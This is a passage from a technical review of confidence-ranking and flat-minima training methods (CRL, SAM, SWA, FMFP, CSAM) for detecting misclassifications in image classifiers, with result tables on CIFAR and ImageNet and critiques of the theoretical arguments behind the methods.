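|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30 ± 0.06% | 93.63 ± 0.08% | −0.67 | 90.13% | 93.59% |
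| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.91 ± 0.07% | 95.42 ± 0.20% | −0.49 | 93.14% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78 ± 0.16% | 94.33 ± 0.13% | −0.45 | 93.14% | 93.70% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.30 ± 0.25% | 74.01 ± 0.10% | +0.71 | 84.91% | 86.63% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.76 ± 0.18% | 81.31 ± 0.28% | +0.55 | 88.50% | 89.01% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.96 ± 0.20% | 77.27 ± 0.40% | +0.31 | 86.20% | 87.01% |
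| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.92 ± 0.43% | 65.39 ± 0.51% | −0.53 | 86.49% | 86.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 65.96 ± 0.61% | 66.79 ± 0.31% | +0.83 | 86.22% | 87.02% |

With three runs in each group, a difference must be roughly three times its standard error to be unlikely to be due to chance. The three accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 are about 4 to 12 times their standard errors. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gain is 4.6 times its standard error for ResNet110, 2.9 times for WideResNet and only 1.2 times for DenseNet. Neither change on Tiny-ImageNet meets this threshold.

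The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 also appears in the 2022 version of the audit. Zhu and colleagues did not report accuracies for CRL there, but the gap between AURC and E-AURC implies a drop of about 0.4 points for ResNet110 and 0.7 points for WideResNet.

The same calculation casts doubt on the drop for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. The two scores for standard training imply an accuracy of 64.7%, not the printed 65.92%. The other three Tiny-ImageNet accuracies in the table agree with their scores to within 0.1 points. If the printed accuracy is the mistake, CRL raised accuracy on both networks.

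Whether CRL's better ranking makes up for its lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the network. For ResNet110, errors on the 10,000 test images rose from 570 to 637, but the ranking improved so much that AURC fell from 0.0095 to 0.0066. AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and AUROC, improved by about 16%. For WideResNet, AURC improved from 0.0048 to 0.0040, but AUGRC barely changed. DenseNet's AURC stayed at 0.0057 and its AUGRC became about 5% worse, so its higher AUROC did not benefit the user on average.

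### Why accuracy rises on one dataset and falls on another

CRL most likely produces these gains by limiting overfitting. It holds down confidence in images that the network learned late, which discourages the network from memorising ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples. Moon and colleagues tracked a ResNet110 during training on CIFAR-100 and found that, without CRL, its confidence ranking got worse as it overfitted. With CRL, the ranking kept improving even when the network overfitted slightly.

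CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so overfitting probably lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the hard images may be more useful for placing the class boundaries, and CRL reduces what the network learns from them. This would also explain why the margin version of the loss had larger effects in both directions.

Differences in the training recipe also fit this account. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. Moon and colleagues set it to 0.0001 and Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.0005, so the ordinary networks in Zhu's experiments already had more protection against overfitting. For ResNet110 and DenseNet on both CIFAR datasets, the effect of CRL on accuracy was 0.3 to 1.1 points less favourable in the reruns than in the original experiments. However, the number of epochs also differed, and neither group tested different weight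 decay values with and without CRL.

Scarce data alone doesn't make CRL helpful. Zhu and colleagues also trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They added CRL to three methods designed for such imbalance, and accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.52 points. Most of these drops are well within the spread over runs, but CRL never raised accuracy as it did on the full CIFAR-100. AUROC rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two.

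Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network learns rare classes poorly, so its predictions on them have low confidence, as errors do. CRL could make this worse because images from a rare class will tend to have poor records, and the loss holds down confidence in them even after the network has begun to classify them correctly. A poor record can mean either that an image is ambiguous or that the network has seen too few images of its class.

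### A contrastive loss on the features

CRL compares confidences, but a loss can also compare the internal features from which the network computes them. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, add such a loss to cross-entropy. Take a training image of a cat. The loss pulls its features towards those of cats that the network classified correctly, and away from those of other animals that it mistook for cats. If $z$ is the image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, $P$ the set of correctly classified cats and $N$ the set of mistaken ones, the loss is

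$$L_{\text{CSC}}=-\frac{\text{MSP}(x)}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=0.1$. For an image with an MSP of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to one real cat and 0.6 to one dog mistaken for a cat, the loss is 0.11. If the similarity to the dog were also 0.8, the loss would be 0.62. Multiplying by the MSP gives most weight to images on which the network is confident. Removing that factor made selective risk worse at every coverage on CIFAR-100.

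This method depends on training errors because they make up the set $N$. A single batch may contain too few errors, so Wu and colleagues keep the features of earlier correct and wrong predictions in two queues. They train with cross-entropy alone at first and use MSP as the final confidence score.

Over five runs, full-coverage error was lower with the correctness ranking loss than with ordinary training on all three datasets where the two were compared. It fell from 6.25% to 5.97% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.19% to 26.55% on CIFAR-100. On CelebA, where the network classified celebrity photographs by whether people had labelled the face attractive, it fell from 19.30% to 18.71%. Each reduction is larger than the spread between runs.

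The benefit at lower coverage varied by dataset. On CelebA, error at 50% coverage fell from 5.92% to 4.93%, a larger drop than the gain in accuracy alone would explain. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 4.36% to 3.95%, but at 30% coverage the two methods were almost equal. On CIFAR-10 they were already equal at 80% coverage.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared their method with published results for Self-Adaptive Training with entropy minimisation and MSP. Their method had a full-coverage error of 26.26%, against 27.27% for the older method, and an error at 50% coverage of 4.79%, against 5.57%. To separate ranking from accuracy, they also tested their network after only 100 epochs, when its full-coverage error was 27.31%. Its error at 50% coverage was then 5.33%, so about a third of the advantage remained at nearly equal accuracy. At 90% coverage it was slightly worse than the older method.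 Better classification therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement on ImageNet, as it did for the abstention methods.

A ranking loss can also train a separate confidence estimator, which removes the risk to the classifier's accuracy. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) tests this with ConfidNet, a network that learns to judge another network's predictions. ConfidNet trained with the ranking loss had an AUROC of 91.49% on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 classifier. In results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce for the same kind of classifier, standard ConfidNet had an AUROC of 92.05% and MSP had 91.18%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points. The ranking loss showed no clear advantage over standard ConfidNet or MSP.

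## How flat-minima training works and why it might expose errors

Flat-minima training changes how the optimiser moves through the space of possible weights, so that training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Unlike the correctness ranking loss, the calibration regularisers and the abstention methods, it does not alter the loss or the labels, and it does not need the extra output that abstention methods add. Researchers developed the two main methods, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), to make networks more accurate, and Zhu and colleagues later combined them as FMFP (Flat Minima for Failure Prediction). A loss of accuracy would therefore be surprising, but it is less obvious why a flat minimum should help detect a network's errors.

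### SAM: minimising the worst nearby loss

A network with millions of weights can reach the same low training loss at many different settings, and some of these work much better on new data than others. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed choosing among them by the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights $\theta$. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, SAM's objective is

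$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.010 and a curvature of 10, and a flat one has a loss of 0.015 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training favours the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. SAM instead minimises the worst loss within distance $\rho$, which near a minimum is the loss at the minimum plus half the curvature times $\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.05$, that gives 0.0225 for the sharp minimum and 0.0163 for the flat one, so SAM's objective favours the flat one.

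Searching for the exact worst point at every step would take too long. For a small change $\epsilon$, the loss is roughly $L(\theta)+\epsilon^\top\nabla L(\theta)$, which is largest when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient and has the full length $\rho$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}$$

SAM computes a second gradient at this perturbed point and applies it to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

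$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$$

The exact derivative has a further term because $\hat\epsilon$ depends on $\theta$. Foret and colleagues dropped that term to save time, and found in an initial experiment that including it made the results worse. Each update still needs two gradients, about twice the usual computation, so in their comparisons they let ordinary networks train for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still cut a WideResNet's error on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%.

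An example with a single weight shows the effect of one SAM update. Take the loss $L(\theta)=5\theta^2$, which has its minimum at zero and a gradient of $10\theta$, and start at $\theta=0.01$ with $\eta=\rho=0.05$. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weight to 0.005, halfway to the minimum. SAM first steps uphill to 0.06, where the gradient is 0.6, and then moves the original weight by $0.05\times0.6=0.03$ to $-0.02$, twice as far from the minimum as it started. Further updates move the weight back and forth across the minimum, at a distance that approaches about 0.017. With the flatter loss $L(\theta)=0.5\theta^2$, the same SAM update moves the weight from 0.01 to 0.007, closer to the minimum.

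SAM therefore does not settle easily in a narrow valley of the loss. In a network with many weights, it can drift along the valley to a wider part. *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that the largest curvature of the loss decreases as SAM proceeds.

### SWA: averaging checkpoints

SWA reaches flat regions without any perturbation. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, observed that training with a fairly high learning rate circles around the edge of a region of good weights and never reaches its centre. Averaging several checkpoints gives a point nearer the centre. If $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$ is the average of $n$ checkpoints and $\theta$ is a new one, the update is

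$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\theta}{n+1}$$

For example, if a weight has averaged 0.4 over two checkpoints and is 0.7 in the third, the new average is 0.5.

To collect checkpoints that are both varied and good, Izmailov and colleagues use either a constant or a cyclical learning rate. In a cycle of $c$ iterations, the rate falls in a straight line towards its minimum and then jumps back up:

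$$\alpha(i) = (1-t)\,\alpha_1 + t\,\alpha_2, \qquad t=\frac{\mathrm{mod}(i-1,\,c)+1}{c}$$

With $c=4$, $\alpha_1=0.05$ and $\alpha_2=0.01$, the learning rates are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and then 0.04 again. The high rates move the weights to a new place and the low ones improve them there, so SWA saves a checkpoint at the end of each cycle. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using statistics recorded during training. No statistics exist for the averaged weights, because the network never ran with them during training, so networks with batch normalisation need one more pass over the training data at the end.

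Izmailov and colleagues attribute the benefit to a small shift between the valleys of training loss and test error, which have similar shapes. A point at the edge of the training valley can lie outside the test valley, while a central point probably lies inside both. The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than an ordinary one, but its accuracy was more than 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-100 and more than 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-10. In tests along ten random directions, they had to move much further from the averaged weights than from the ordinary ones to raise the error by the same amount.

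Flatness may not be the only reason SWA works. According to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), averaging reduces noise in the weights and might act as a substitute for lowering the learning rate. Izmailov and colleagues also interpret SWA as an approximation to an ensemble of the networks it averages. Ensembles ranked predictions better than any other method in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, so SWA could improve the ranking used for failure detection because it resembles an ensemble, even if flatness had no effect.

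### The FMFP algorithm

FMFP makes its updates with SAM and averages the resulting weights with SWA. Zhu and colleagues give the steps for each iteration:

1. Draw a batch of training images and compute the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Scale this gradient to length $\rho$ to get the perturbation $\hat\epsilon$.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$, multiply it by the current learning rate and subtract the result from $\theta$.
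4. If averaging has started and a learning-rate cycle has just ended, add $\theta$ to the running average.

Training always continues from $\theta$, not from the averaged weights, which the algorithm returns after the last iteration. The finished network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one, and its confidence is the usual MSP.

Averaging began at epoch 120 of 200 in the CIFAR experiments and at epoch 50 of 90 for Tiny-ImageNet. Both SWA and FMFP started from an ordinary network's checkpoint at that epoch and then used the cyclical learning rate. The pseudocode applies SAM from the first iteration, but if FMFP started from an ordinary checkpoint, SAM must have been active for only the last 80 epochs on CIFAR.

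In Zhu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, ordinary training cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epochs 80, 130 and 170. SWA and FMFP branched off just before the last two cuts and used a cyclical learning rate instead. They therefore differ from ordinary training in their learning rates as well as in how they seek flat minima. The main comparisons include SAM alone and SWA alone, but no network trained with the cyclical rate and without averaging, so they can't separate the effect of the cyclical rate from that of averaging.

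### Reliable overfitting

Zhu and colleagues were partly responding to a problem they call reliable overfitting. When they trained a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, its test accuracy kept rising in the last phases of training while its AUROC fell. They report the same pattern for other networks and datasets. The name alludes to robust overfitting, in which a network trained to withstand maliciously altered inputs gets worse at doing so late in training. Other researchers had already used flat minima to reduce robust overfitting.

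Stopping an ordinary training run early would keep the higher AUROC for detecting errors, but the early checkpoints are much less accurate. With flat-minima training, the AUROC in Zhu and colleagues' experiments kept improving until the end and the final accuracy was also higher, which removed the reason to stop early.

One plausible explanation is that the network memorises odd training images late in training and then makes confident errors on similar test images. If memorising an odd image depends on finely tuned weights, a small perturbation to those weights will undo it. SAM computes its gradient at perturbed weights, so it would penalise that kind of fit. Averaging could have a similar effect if the fit differs between checkpoints.

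However, a falling AUROC doesn't prove that the confidence scores have become less useful. As Models A and C showed, AUROC also falls when a classifier corrects errors that were easy to detect. The user may even be better off with the later checkpoint. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% while AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.90, AUGRC improves from 0.0113 to 0.0074, so the later network makes fewer undetected errors on average over all coverages. Zhu and colleagues illustrate reliable overfitting with accuracy and AUROC curves, which alone can't show how much of the decline harms a user.

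### Flatness as a confidence margin

Zhu and colleagues' main argument for flat minima is that small changes of weights there rarely turn correct predictions into wrong ones. A correct prediction becomes wrong when another class becomes more probable than the right one, which is harder if the right class leads by a large margin. They therefore conjecture that correct predictions have larger margins at a flat minimum, and that the confidence gap between correct and wrong predictions is larger too.

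The step from stability to a large margin is weak. Let $m$ be the difference between the two largest logits. To a first approximation, the smallest change of weights that reverses the prediction has length

$$\frac{m}{\|\nabla_\theta m\|_2}$$

A prediction can be stable because the margin $m$ is large or because $m$ responds little to the weights. With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10, a weight change of length 0.2 reverses the prediction. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, reversing it takes a change of length 0.5. The second prediction is more stable, although it is less confident.

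The argument also needs a reason for wrong predictions to lose confidence. Flatness is a property of the loss on the training images, nearly all of which the network classifies correctly by the end of training. A confident mistake on a test image could be just as stable as a correct prediction. The argument would work if the network relied on features supported by many training images when it classified typical images, and on features supported by few when it made mistakes. Flat-minima training might then preserve confidence on typical images and reduce it on misclassified ones. This is a reasonable guess about image data, but it doesn't follow from the definition of flatness.

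Zhu and colleagues give two further reasons why flat minima might expose errors. They cite theoretical work showing that flat minima lead to features that do not depend on irrelevant details of the input. Such details, for example a background that usually appears with another class, often cause confident errors, so features that do not depend on them should leave a misclassified image closer to the boundary between classes. They also cite work linking flat minima to regions where many settings of the weights fit the data, and this would make the network's confidence reflect more of its uncertainty.

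Their measurements support the conclusion better than their reasoning does. On test images, FMFP greatly lowered confidence in wrong predictions and kept confidence in correct ones roughly the same, which widened the average gap. Those results can't show whether flatness, the learning-rate cycles or the resemblance to an ensemble caused the change.

### A bound on loss, not on ranking

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues added a more formal argument based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss on new data of a classifier with randomly perturbed weights. If $v$ is random noise whose standard deviation in each weight is $\alpha\|\theta\|$, then with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

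$$\mathbb{E}_v[L_{\text{new}}(\theta+v)] \le L(\theta) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_v[L(\theta+v)]-L(\theta)\bigr) + 4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

The term in large brackets measures sharpness as the average increase in training loss when noise disturbs the weights. This term is small at flat minima, which lowers the bound. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flat minima bring the network closer to the Bayes classifier, whose probabilities are the best basis for rejecting inputs under Chow's rule.

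The paper's printed formula has $1/(2\alpha)$ where the version above has $1/(2\alpha^2)$. The squared form follows from the paper's choice of noise, because the theorem's penalty is $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma=\alpha\|\theta\|$. The correction makes the last term much larger for large networks. For a network with a million weights, 50,000 training images, $\delta=0.05$ and noise about a tenth as long as the weight vector, so that $\alpha=0.0001$, the last term is 126 with the square and 1.27 without it. An error rate can't exceed 1, so neither version guarantees anything about this network.

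The theorem behind SAM has the same limitation. Foret and colleagues note in their proof that the bound holds trivially once the weight vector is longer than $\rho\sqrt{e^{4n/k}-1}$, where $k$ is the number of weights. For the same network and $\rho=0.05$, that length is 0.024, far shorter than the weight vector of any useful network. The theorem also assumes that adding random noise to the weights doesn't reduce the expected loss on new data. Foret and colleagues use the bound mainly to motivate SAM's objective, and support the method with experiments.

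Even a tight PAC-Bayes bound would limit only the loss. If the loss is the error rate, the argument supports better accuracy but does not determine how predictions are ranked by confidence. If the loss is cross-entropy, a modest reduction need not improve that ranking, as the two-group task showed. The PAC-Bayes argument is therefore a better reason to expect flat minima to preserve accuracy than to expect them to improve failure detection.

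### Does sharpness measure anything real?

Sharpness depends partly on how the weights represent the classifier, but both arguments treat it as a property of the classifier alone. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) recounts this objection from Dinh and colleagues, who showed in 2017 how to rewrite a network that works well on new data so that its sharpness becomes arbitrarily large.

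A sharpness value alone can't determine how well a network detects its errors, because rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing any output. For example, a model with two weights might multiply its input by $ab$ and have the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10,\ b=0.1$ give identical outputs for every input, but the largest curvature of the loss, which is $a^2+b^2$ wherever $ab=1$, is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second. In many neural networks, scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down can likewise change sharpness while leaving accuracy, confidences and AUROC the same.

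SAM and SWA may still help. Training doesn't choose arbitrarily among equivalent settings, and the penalty on large weights discourages lopsided ones such as 10 and 0.1. Some methods also take the scale of the weights into account, including ASAM, a variant of SAM. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues, this correction did not clearly improve on SAM. ASAM was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 (94.8% against 94.5%) but less accurate on CIFAR-100 (74.1% against 74.9%), where its ECE was also much higher (0.065 against 0.016).

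Jiang and colleagues tested how well more than 40 measures predict accuracy on new data, using over 10,000 trained networks. Measures based on sharpness had the strongest correlations. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives their scores for two measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights, which were 0.360 for average sharpness and 0.398 for worst-case sharpness. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means the measure ranks the networks perfectly, so a measure scoring 0.398 puts roughly 70% of the compared pairs of networks in the right order.

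Later results were less favourable. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) recounts a 2023 study of modern networks and training settings, which found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with performance on new data. Other work from the same year proved that flatness guarantees good performance in some cases, but also found cases where even the flattest models perform poorly on new data. These studies concern accuracy, so a relation between flatness and the ranking of errors would need a separate test.

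### SAM, entropy and CSAM

Tan and colleagues looked for a more direct link between SAM and confidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the labelled class of a training image, and $\tilde p$ the same probability after SAM's uphill step. They prove that, if the loss doesn't curve downwards too strongly along that step, $\tilde p$ is smaller than $p$ by at least a factor that depends on $\rho$ and the length of the gradient:

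$$\tilde p \le e^{-\rho\|\nabla \ell(\theta)\|/2}\,p$$

From this they derive a lower bound on the loss $\tilde\ell=-\log\tilde p$ that SAM minimises:

$$\tilde\ell \ge \ell - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}$$

Here $\ell=-\log p$ is the ordinary loss, and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. Because $\lambda$ is greater than 1, Tan and colleagues conclude that SAM implicitly raises $H(p)$, which counteracts overconfidence much as focal loss does.

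The inequality is too weak to prove this. Its right-hand side is never greater than $\ell$, so the inequality already follows from the fact that an uphill step raises the loss. For $p=0.95$ and $\tilde p=0.90$, the right-hand side is about $-0.02$, which is below any cross-entropy loss because none is negative. Minimising a loss also doesn't necessarily minimise a lower bound on it.

The experiments are more convincing. When Tan and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.2 for two ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the entropy rose steadily in every case. Accuracy also kept rising on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then fell, while calibration improved and then got worse. SAM can therefore lower accuracy if $\rho$ is too large.

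Higher entropy would explain better calibration, but not better failure detection. Let $p$ be the probability of the labelled class. Raising entropy lowers the confidence of a correct prediction with $p=0.99$, and also that of an error with $p=0.01$, because the labelled class gains probability at the expense of the others. The entropy term is equally steep at both values, so there is no reason to expect it to widen the confidence gap between correct predictions and errors.

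Tan and colleagues also propose a variant called CSAM, or calibrated SAM, which gives less weight to examples that the network still classifies confidently after the uphill step. In the second of SAM's two gradients, it replaces the loss with

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{CSAM}} = \begin{cases} -\log\tilde p & \text{if } \tilde p\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] -(1+\tilde p)^{-\gamma}\log\tilde p & \text{if } \tilde p>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

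Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary SAM. With $\gamma=2$, an example with $\tilde p=0.9$ keeps 28% of its loss, whereas focal loss with the same $\gamma$ would leave it 1%. Tan and colleagues reported these results, using SGD (ordinary gradient descent on small batches) as the standard method for the first three networks and AdamW, another common optimiser, for the two vision transformers:

| Network and data | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, SAM | Accuracy, CSAM | ECE, standard | ECE, SAM | ECE, CSAM |
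|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.83% | 96.91% | 96.97% | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.01% | 82.93% | 83.07% | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.97% | 77.32% | 77.95% | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet | 65.03% | 69.21% | 70.01% | 0.091 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet | 71.35% | 75.42% | 75.91% | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

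SAM raised accuracy and improved calibration in all five comparisons, with the largest gains for the transformers. CSAM's further accuracy gains on the CIFAR datasets are within the variation between runs, and in another of the paper's tables its CIFAR-10 accuracy is 96.87%, slightly below SAM's. On ImageNet, CSAM gained another 0.5 to 0.8 points, but Tan and colleagues don't report the variation between runs there. $\gamma$ affects calibration more than accuracy. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with $\rho=0.1$, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.5 cut ECE from 0.008 to 0.005, and raising it to 2 increased ECE to 0.020, while accuracy stayed between 94.7% and 94.9%.

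The paper also lists an AUROC for each method without defining it. The standard WideResNet scores 98.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.14% in Zhu and colleagues' audit, so this AUROC probably measures something other than how well correct predictions are separated from errors.

Tan and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss for a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 with different methods. It was 632 with SGD, 584 with label smoothing, 497 with focal loss, 178 with SAM and 148 with CSAM. They see a link between flatness and calibration, but it is loose. Focal loss cut ECE from 0.130 to 0.019 while lowering curvature by only about a fifth, and label smoothing cut ECE to 0.023 with a change in curvature smaller than the spread between runs. Label smoothing also damages the ranking of predictions, so a network can be better calibrated and no sharper, yet worse at detecting its errors.

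## What flat-minima training does to accuracy and failure detection

SAM, SWA and FMFP, which combines the two, have the best accuracy record of the methods covered so far. In most tests they improved both base accuracy and the ranking of predictions. The few losses of accuracy are small and may be due to chance. However, much of the improvement in AURC on harder datasets comes from fewer errors rather than better ranking. SAM also roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

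### Results on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues trained each network three times with each method and used MSP as the confidence score throughout:

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | Standard | 94.30 ± 0.06% | 90.13% | 0.0095 |
| | SAM | 94.78 ± 0.19% | 94.15% | 0.0049 |
| | SWA | 94.10 ± 0.12% | 93.77% | 0.0058 |
| | FMFP | 94.36 ± 0.09% | 94.07% | 0.0053 |
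| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard | 95.91 ± 0.07% | 93.14% | 0.0048 |
| | SAM | 96.54 ± 0.09% | 94.52% | 0.0030 |
| | SWA | 96.28 ± 0.08% | 95.63% | 0.0026 |
| | FMFP | 96.55 ± 0.08% | 95.71% | 0.0023 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | Standard | 73.30 ± 0.25% | 84.91% | 0.0891 |
| | SAM | 75.19 ± 0.17% | 86.08% | 0.0741 |
| | SWA | 75.61 ± 0.40% | 86.72% | 0.0690 |
| | FMFP | 75.60 ± 0.39% | 87.38% | 0.0671 |
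| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Standard | 80.76 ± 0.18% | 88.50% | 0.0468 |
| | SAM | 81.80 ± 0.13% | 88.62% | 0.0424 |
| | SWA | 82.00 ± 0.07% | 89.69% | 0.0381 |
| | FMFP | 82.18 ± 0.20% | 89.91% | 0.0370 |

FMFP's accuracy gains on CIFAR-100 are more than eight times their standard errors. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet's gain is just as clear, but the ResNet110's gain of 0.06 points is indistinguishable from zero. On Tiny-ImageNet, FMFP raised accuracy from 65.92% to 67.39% for a ResNet-18 and from 65.96% to 68.49% for a ResNet-50.

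SWA alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 94.1% for the ResNet110 and from 94.78% to 94.62% for a DenseNet. These losses are 2.6 and 1.5 times their standard errors, so with three runs each they could be due to chance. AURC still improved for both networks. The ResNet110's AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and AUROC, improved by a quarter, so a user who rejects doubtful inputs would prefer the SWA version of that network.

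Adding averaging to SAM did not always help. On CIFAR-10, SAM alone was more accurate than FMFP for both the ResNet110 and the DenseNet, and it also had better AURC for the ResNet110. On CIFAR-100, SAM alone raised the WideResNet's accuracy by a point but left its AUROC almost unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of averaging the ResNet110's checkpoints from after epoch 100. An equal average gave 94.52% accuracy and an AUROC of 93.65% on CIFAR-10. A "greedy" average, which favours checkpoints that help accuracy, gave 94.68% and 93.14%. FMFP had lower accuracy than either but a higher AUROC. These differences are small compared with the gap in AUROC between the averaged networks and standard training.

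FMFP also improved calibration and, unlike label smoothing and mixup, did not harm the ranking. For ResNet110, it cut ECE from 0.038 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.150 to 0.023 on CIFAR-100.

### Fewer errors or better-ranked errors?

AURC falls both when a classifier makes fewer errors and when it ranks them better. The base error rate $r$ and the normalised E-AURC, written $q$ here, separate the two effects. A $q$ of 0 means a perfect ranking and a $q$ of 1 a random one, and AURC is approximately

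$$\text{AURC} = r + (1-q)(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For the ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, FMFP lowered $r$ from 0.267 to 0.244 and $q$ from 0.218 to 0.163. If only $r$ had changed, AURC would have fallen from 0.0891 to 0.0787. It actually fell to 0.0671, so accuracy explains 47% of the improvement. Changing $q$ first and $r$ second puts accuracy's share at 43%. The table below gives the average of the two calculations for each network:

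| Dataset and network | Accuracy gain in points | $q$, standard | $q$, FMFP | Share of AURC gain due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.6 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.060 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 2.3 | 0.218 | 0.163 | 45% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1.4 | 0.157 | 0.124 | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 1.8 | 0.185 | 0.154 | 54% |
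| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.7 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 81% |

For standard training, the last row uses the accuracy of 64.7% implied by AURC and E-AURC, not the printed 65.92%.

FMFP improved the ranking in all eight cases, so its benefit goes beyond higher accuracy. Better ranking accounts for 72 to 98% of the improvement on CIFAR-10, where the networks already make few errors, but only about half of it on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks misclassify about a third of the images, most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. This split is only arithmetic and does not identify separate causes, because a change in the weights that corrects some errors also changes the network's confidence in those that remain.

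One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons makes FMFP look better than it is. With a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, they report an AURC of 0.073 for FMFP and 0.113 for standard training, but they copied the second figure from the ConfidNet paper. The scores imply an accuracy of 74% for the FMFP network and 67% for the copied baseline. That gap is larger than any FMFP produced in the comparisons above.

### Rare classes, corrupted images and unknown classes

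Zhu and colleagues also added FMFP to three training methods for imbalanced data and tested them on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six comparisons, FMFP raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points and AUROC by 1.3 to 1.9 points. With the most accurate method on imbalanced CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.0% and cut AURC from 0.058 to 0.043. CRL lowered accuracy in the same six comparisons.

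Zhu and colleagues tested the networks on inputs unlike their training data, using CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. Averaged over all 75 combinations, FMFP raised the ResNet110's AUROC from 79.9% to 85.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 77.4% to 80.6% on corrupted CIFAR-100. The gains for the other two networks were similar. On the most severe defocus blur, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 13 points. FMFP's AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10 was still below the 90.1% that standard training achieved on clean images. The results cover only how well confidence ranked correct predictions above errors, not how accuracy on the corrupted images changed.

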